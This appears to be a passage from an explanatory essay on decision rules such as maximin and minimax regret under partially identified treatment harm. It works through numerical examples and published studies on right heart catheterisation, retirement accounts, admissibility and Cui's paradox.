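| Case | Maximin | Minimax regret or uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49/0.21 trial | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| Deadly disease | 11 | 22 |
| Small gain | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Equal options | 0 | 0 |

The choice between maximin and minimax regret matters only if λ falls between the two limits, as λ = 2 does for the 0.49/0.21 trial. For an agent that can't decide between λ = 1 and λ = 10, settling on a value of λ is more important than choosing between these two rules.

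### Counting both errors

An agent can wrongly refuse a treatment or wrongly give one. For 1,000 people, the numbers at stake are as follows.

| Case | Good outcomes lost, on balance, by refusing | People the treatment may harm | People it may help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49/0.21 trial | 280 | 0 to 210 | 280 to 490 |
| Deadly disease | 550 | 0 to 50 | 550 to 600 |
| Small gain | 30 | 0 to 70 | 30 to 100 |
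| Equal options | 0 | 0 to 500 | 0 to 500 |

The net loss from refusing is the same at every value of H, because each additional person harmed is matched by an additional person helped. In the 0.49/0.21 trial, a hospital that refuses the drug has 280 fewer survivors per 1,000 patients, whether the drug would kill none of them or 210.

Whether refusing is overcautious depends on how much weight the agent gives to each person harmed. If the drug harms h people in 1,000, its net value for the group is 280 − λh, where λ is that weight.

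| λ | No one harmed | 100 harmed | 210 harmed | Refusing is a mistake if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 280 | 280 | 280 | always |
| 1 | 280 | 180 | 70 | always |
| 2 | 280 | 80 | −140 | fewer than 140 are harmed |
| 10 | 280 | −720 | −1,820 | fewer than 28 are harmed |

Two people who disagree about refusing the drug may therefore disagree about morality, about pharmacology, or about both. A critic who objects that refusal means 280 fewer survivors is right for any λ up to 1.33, wherever H lies in its interval. Above 1.33, the critic also needs a reason to think that H is low. A defender of refusal at λ = 2 needs a reason to take values of H above 0.14 seriously, and must accept that it can be right to forgo 490 rescues to avoid 210 deaths.

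Adding up the results of the four cases shows roughly what each rule gives up. Suppose 1,000 people face each case, and an agent using a cap treats whenever the cap permits it.

| Rule | Good outcomes lost, on balance | Largest number harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Strict cap | 310 | 50 |
| Maximin | 310 | 50 |
| Minimax regret or uniform prior | 30 | 260 |
| Lenient cap | 0 | 830 |

Moving from maximin to minimax regret gains 280 good outcomes and exposes up to 210 more people to harm. Moving on to the lenient cap gains only another 30 good outcomes and exposes up to 570 more people, because it allows the two treatments with little or no average benefit. These totals depend on the choice of cases, and a set with more deadly diseases would make all the rules look alike.

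### Right heart catheterisation

Ben-Michael and colleagues compare several of these rules using records that Connors and colleagues published in 1996 on 5,735 intensive care patients. Of these patients, 2,184 had right heart catheterisation, in which doctors pass a tube into the pulmonary artery. A good outcome is being alive after 30 days. Doctors chose who had the procedure, so the analysis has to assume that the recorded medical and social characteristics account for every relevant difference between the two groups. Under that assumption, the procedure raised mortality by an estimated 4.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2.

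The study fixes the gain from saving a patient at 1 and varies the loss from killing one between 0.5 and 2, so harm aversion, λ, runs from −0.5, where failing to save a patient is worse than killing one, to 1. The benchmark policy is to never use the procedure when λ is positive and to always use it otherwise. Reversing these benchmarks would just give the policy that maximises expected survival. Ben-Michael and colleagues also learn a minimax-regret policy at each λ.

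The first policies use only a patient's estimated probability of surviving two months and whether the patient has a do-not-resuscitate order. Each policy gives the procedure to everyone whose probability is below a cut-off, with separate cut-offs for patients with and without an order. The table shows who gets the procedure.

| λ | Measured against always or never using it | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
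| −0.5 | nearly everyone without an order and most with one | more patients without an order than at λ = 0, none with one |
| 0 | patients without an order whose survival probability is below 50% | the same patients |
| 1 | nobody | some patients with a low probability of survival |

For the last cell, the paper mentions patients with an order, but it also finds that none of them have the procedure even at λ = −0.5, so it presumably means patients without one. The procedure also seems to help patients without an order whose survival probability is above 80%, but a policy with a single cut-off can't select patients at both ends of the scale.

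The rule in the first column goes from treating nearly everyone to treating nobody as the relative weight on harm rises only fourfold. When it treats nearly everyone, it gives the procedure to patients it harms on average. Minimax regret also treats fewer patients as the weight rises, but the change is smaller. Raising λ above 1 can only lower the worst-case value of treating, so an agent with λ = 2 that uses the never-treat benchmark would also treat nobody.

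The second set of policies consists of decision trees, which sort patients using up to three yes-or-no questions in a row. To keep the search manageable, the researchers first picked the ten clinical variables that best predicted how much the procedure changed a patient's chances. The share of patients treated again falls as λ rises, and falls less under minimax regret. The researchers then estimated the largest share of patients each policy could harm and the largest share it could fail to save.

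| Policy | Harmed, at most | Not saved, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Treat almost nobody | close to 0 | 25% |
| Maximise expected survival (λ = 0) | 6% | just over 18% |
| Treat almost everybody | 30% | close to 0 |

Both maximums occur in the same state of the world, where H is at the top of its interval for every group of patients. In that state, going from treating nobody to the middle policy saves roughly 7 patients in 100 and kills 6. The gain is about one survivor per 100 patients, but at λ = 1 the weighted result is 7 − 2 × 6 = −5. This helps explain why a mildly harm-averse agent that uses worst-case reasoning abandons the procedure. Going from the middle policy to treating everybody saves about 18 more and kills 24 more, which is worse even for an agent that only counts survivors.

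A hospital could also choose a point on this trade-off by capping the share of patients harmed and minimising the share it fails to save. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that when the benchmark is always treating or never treating, choosing such a cap amounts to choosing a λ. This cap applies to the whole policy, so the hospital can treat the patients who stand to gain most until it reaches the cap. The strict cap in the table of verdicts doesn't allow this because it accepts or rejects a treatment for everyone.

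Ben-Michael and colleagues simulated trials with 100 to 10,000 participants in which they knew the true H for every patient. As the trials grew, the actual regret of the minimax-regret policy kept falling if the agent weighed gains and losses equally. Otherwise it fell at first, then levelled off at a value that depended on how unequally the agent weighed them.

### Retirement accounts and health

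The study of employers' retirement accounts by Zhang and colleagues is a second application. It uses data from the US Census Bureau's 2022 Survey of Income and Program Participation. Everyone in the sample had a job and a retirement account. For 6,624 of them the account came through their main employer, and for the other 1,695 it didn't. People rated their health in five grades from poor to excellent. The study applies the midpoint rule for graded outcomes, with its threshold C for the share who benefit.

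The researchers learned decision trees with at most two questions and repeated the analysis on 100 resampled versions of the data. The method recommends an employer's account to most people when C is below 0.25 (a loss one third the size of the gain) and to very few when C is above 0.35 (a loss just over half the size of the gain). Few people could confidently say which side of that range their own values fall on. The share of people recommended treatment also varied considerably between resamples near the point where the recommendation reverses. Zhang and colleagues conclude that decision makers should state their valuations before choosing an allocation rule.

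We can learn little about retirement accounts from this result. People with and without an employer's account may differ in ways the survey doesn't record, such as the physical demands of their jobs. A treatment that did nothing could also produce much the same pattern. Suppose the account doesn't change the share of people who give each answer about their health, and 40% give the most common one. The data would then be consistent with any share of people benefiting from 0 to 60%, and the midpoint is 30%. The method would therefore recommend a useless account to everyone at C = 0.25 and to nobody at C = 0.35.

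Using more grades can also change the recommendation. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues with three, five and eight grades of outcome, the turning point moved to higher C as the number of grades increased, mainly because the upper bound on benefit rose. A finer scale gives a person more ways to have moved up a grade unnoticed, so minimax regret favors treatment in more cases.

The simulations also compared ways of estimating the rule. When the statistical models behind the estimates were poor, correcting for their errors made the learned policies considerably better. With accurate models and 5,000 people, an uncorrected estimate did at least as well. Better estimation brings the agent closer to the policy that its chosen rule and threshold require, but it doesn't determine which rule or threshold to choose.

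### A test that every rule passes

The usual first test of a rule in statistical theory is admissibility. In the setting that Montiel Olea and colleagues study, every rule is admissible, so this test cannot eliminate even the worst ones.

Take their example of a government that estimates a policy's effect in another country, and suppose the effect at home is within 2 of the effect abroad. Imagine that rule A fails the test because another rule, B, dominates it, never doing worse and sometimes doing better. The proof shows that this is impossible:

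1. If the effect abroad is 1, the effect at home might be 3 or −1.
2. If it is 3, B must adopt the policy at least as often as A does, on average over possible samples. Otherwise it would do worse than A.
3. If it is −1, B must adopt the policy at most as often as A does.
4. The data come only from abroad, so they have the same distribution in both states. A and B must therefore adopt the policy equally often whenever the effect abroad is 1.
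5. The same reasoning applies to every effect abroad between −2 and 2.
6. When estimates are normally distributed, two rules that adopt the policy equally often across such a range must make the same recommendation for practically every estimate. B is therefore the same rule as A and can't dominate it.

The second and third steps do not determine the rules if the data reveal the effect at home. In that simpler problem, Karlin and Rubin proved in 1956 that any rule is dominated unless it adopts the policy exactly when the estimate exceeds some cut-off. Requiring admissibility therefore excludes many rules, including any that splits the population. Montiel Olea and colleagues call it "quite surprising" that admissibility excludes no rules under partial identification.

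The last step depends on the kind of noise in the data. Suppose that the error in the estimate is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, and that the effects at home and abroad differ by at most 1. An estimate above 2 then proves that the policy works at home. Tossing a coin regardless of the data is inadmissible in this case, because it is better to adopt the policy if the estimate is above 2, reject it if the estimate is below −2, and toss the coin only in between. With normal errors, any true effect could produce an estimate above 2, even if the chance is tiny, so such an estimate doesn't prove that the policy works.

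The argument carries over to harm intervals. Survivor counts from a trial have the property needed for the last step, and for survival rates near 49% and 21%, an agent with λ = 2 can't tell whether treating is better than withholding. Every plan for turning trial results into decisions is therefore admissible for that agent. This includes withholding the drug for the deadly disease after seeing 60% survive with it and 5% without it, since such results would be possible, though very unlikely, even if the drug were bad. Because admissibility doesn't rule out even this plan, it can't help anyone choose between maximin and minimax regret.

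Montiel Olea and colleagues also offer a more hopeful reading, that every method in the literature does well compared with the others in some states. This reassures anyone who feared that a complicated method might be plainly wasteful, but the plan that withholds the drug for the deadly disease also does well compared with the alternatives in some states.

### Optimal by which criterion?

Cui argues that no decision rule can be absolutely optimal under partial identification, because a rule that is best by one criterion can fail another. In the 0.49/0.21 trial at λ = 2, the two options score as follows.

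| Option | Worst value | Largest regret | Average value under a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Withhold | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

Withholding has the better worst-case value, while treating has the smaller regret and the higher average. Everyone who knows the trial results and λ will agree on all six numbers, but they can still disagree about which column to base the decision on, and further analysis of the trial won't resolve that.

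Cui's claim concerns only cases in which the data leave the better option unknown. With the deadly disease, all three columns would favour treating.

Appealing to axioms has the same problem. In the July 2024 version of their paper, Montiel Olea and colleagues note that maximin violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, while minimax regret violates independence from the menu of options. Using a prior avoids both violations, but no trial could correct the prior. Choosing a rule on these grounds therefore requires deciding which defect is least serious.

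### Cui's paradox

Judging rules by how often they turn out to be right can be misleading. Cui gives an example in which a more careful analysis leads to a worse decision. In a population of two equally large groups, a treatment raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.2 in both, from about 0.07 to 0.27 in the first group and from about 0.13 to 0.33 in the second, so the right policy is to treat everyone.

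The analyst has an *instrument* rather than a trial with full compliance. An instrument changes how likely people are to take the treatment but doesn't otherwise affect their outcomes. An example is a random invitation that raises take-up from 50% to 90% in the first group and from about 56% to 96% in the second. There are no unmeasured differences between the people who take the treatment and those who don't, so comparing them within each group would give the right answer. But the analyst doesn't know this, and she uses the Balke–Pearl bounds, which allow for hidden differences. Under minimax regret without splitting, she treats if the largest possible gain exceeds the largest possible loss.

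| Analysis | Bounds on the average effect | Decision | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | −0.293 to 0.307 | treat | yes |
| Second group | −0.302 to 0.298 | withhold | no |
| Both groups together | −0.298 to 0.302 | treat everyone | yes |

An analyst who ignores hidden differences treats everybody, and so does one who allows for them but ignores the groups. An analyst who accounts for both withholds a good treatment from half the population, resulting in 100 fewer good outcomes per 1,000 people. Cui sums this up as "1 + 1 < 2" and says that other rules can lead to the same paradox.

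Minimax regret limits the largest possible loss, and for the second group, withholding does have the smaller maximum, by 0.004, so the example doesn't show that the rule is faulty. If the true effect in that group had been −0.3, the separate analysis would have been right and the pooled one badly wrong. An agent that can treat only part of a group would treat 51% of the first group, 50% of the second and 50% of the two together, so the two analyses would hardly differ. Both would still lose about 100 good outcomes per 1,000, because half the population would go untreated.

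Other criteria give different results with the same numbers. Maximin applied to outcomes leads to treating both groups, since the lowest possible success rates with treatment (0.24 and 0.32) are well above the lowest possible rates without it (0.03 and 0.06). Maximin applied to the gain from treating leads to withholding treatment from both, because either group might do worse with it. Given the true effects in this example, the first version is right and the second is wrong. Other true effects within the same bounds would reverse that, so one invented example is weak evidence for or against a rule.

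The paradox can also arise with harm intervals. Suppose a trial tests one drug on two equally large groups, one with the survival rates of the deadly disease case and the other with those of the small gain case. Across both groups, 76.5% survive with the drug and 47.5% without it, so the average effect is 0.29 and H is at most 0.235. An agent that uses minimax regret at λ = 2 and ignores the groups therefore treats everyone. An agent that considers the groups separately withholds the drug from the second, as in the table of verdicts. If the drug harms nobody, the first agent is right about both groups, and the second agent loses 30 good outcomes per 1,000 people in the untreated group. If the drug harms 70 in 1,000 people in that group, the second agent avoids a weighted loss of 110 per 1,000.

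Cui concludes that an analyst should begin with a standard analysis and change a recommendation only where the bounds prove it wrong. In his data on education and wages, a standard analysis recommended further education for 2,106 of the 3,010 men, and most of its recommendations stayed the same after he checked them against the bounds. This approach is reasonable when the standard analysis rests on a believable assumption, such as that the important differences between people are recorded in the data.

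For a harm-averse agent with trial data, though, the advice amounts to choosing a benchmark. In the 0.49/0.21 trial at λ = 2, the agent cannot prove from the bounds that either treating or withholding is wrong, so it stays with whichever it started with.
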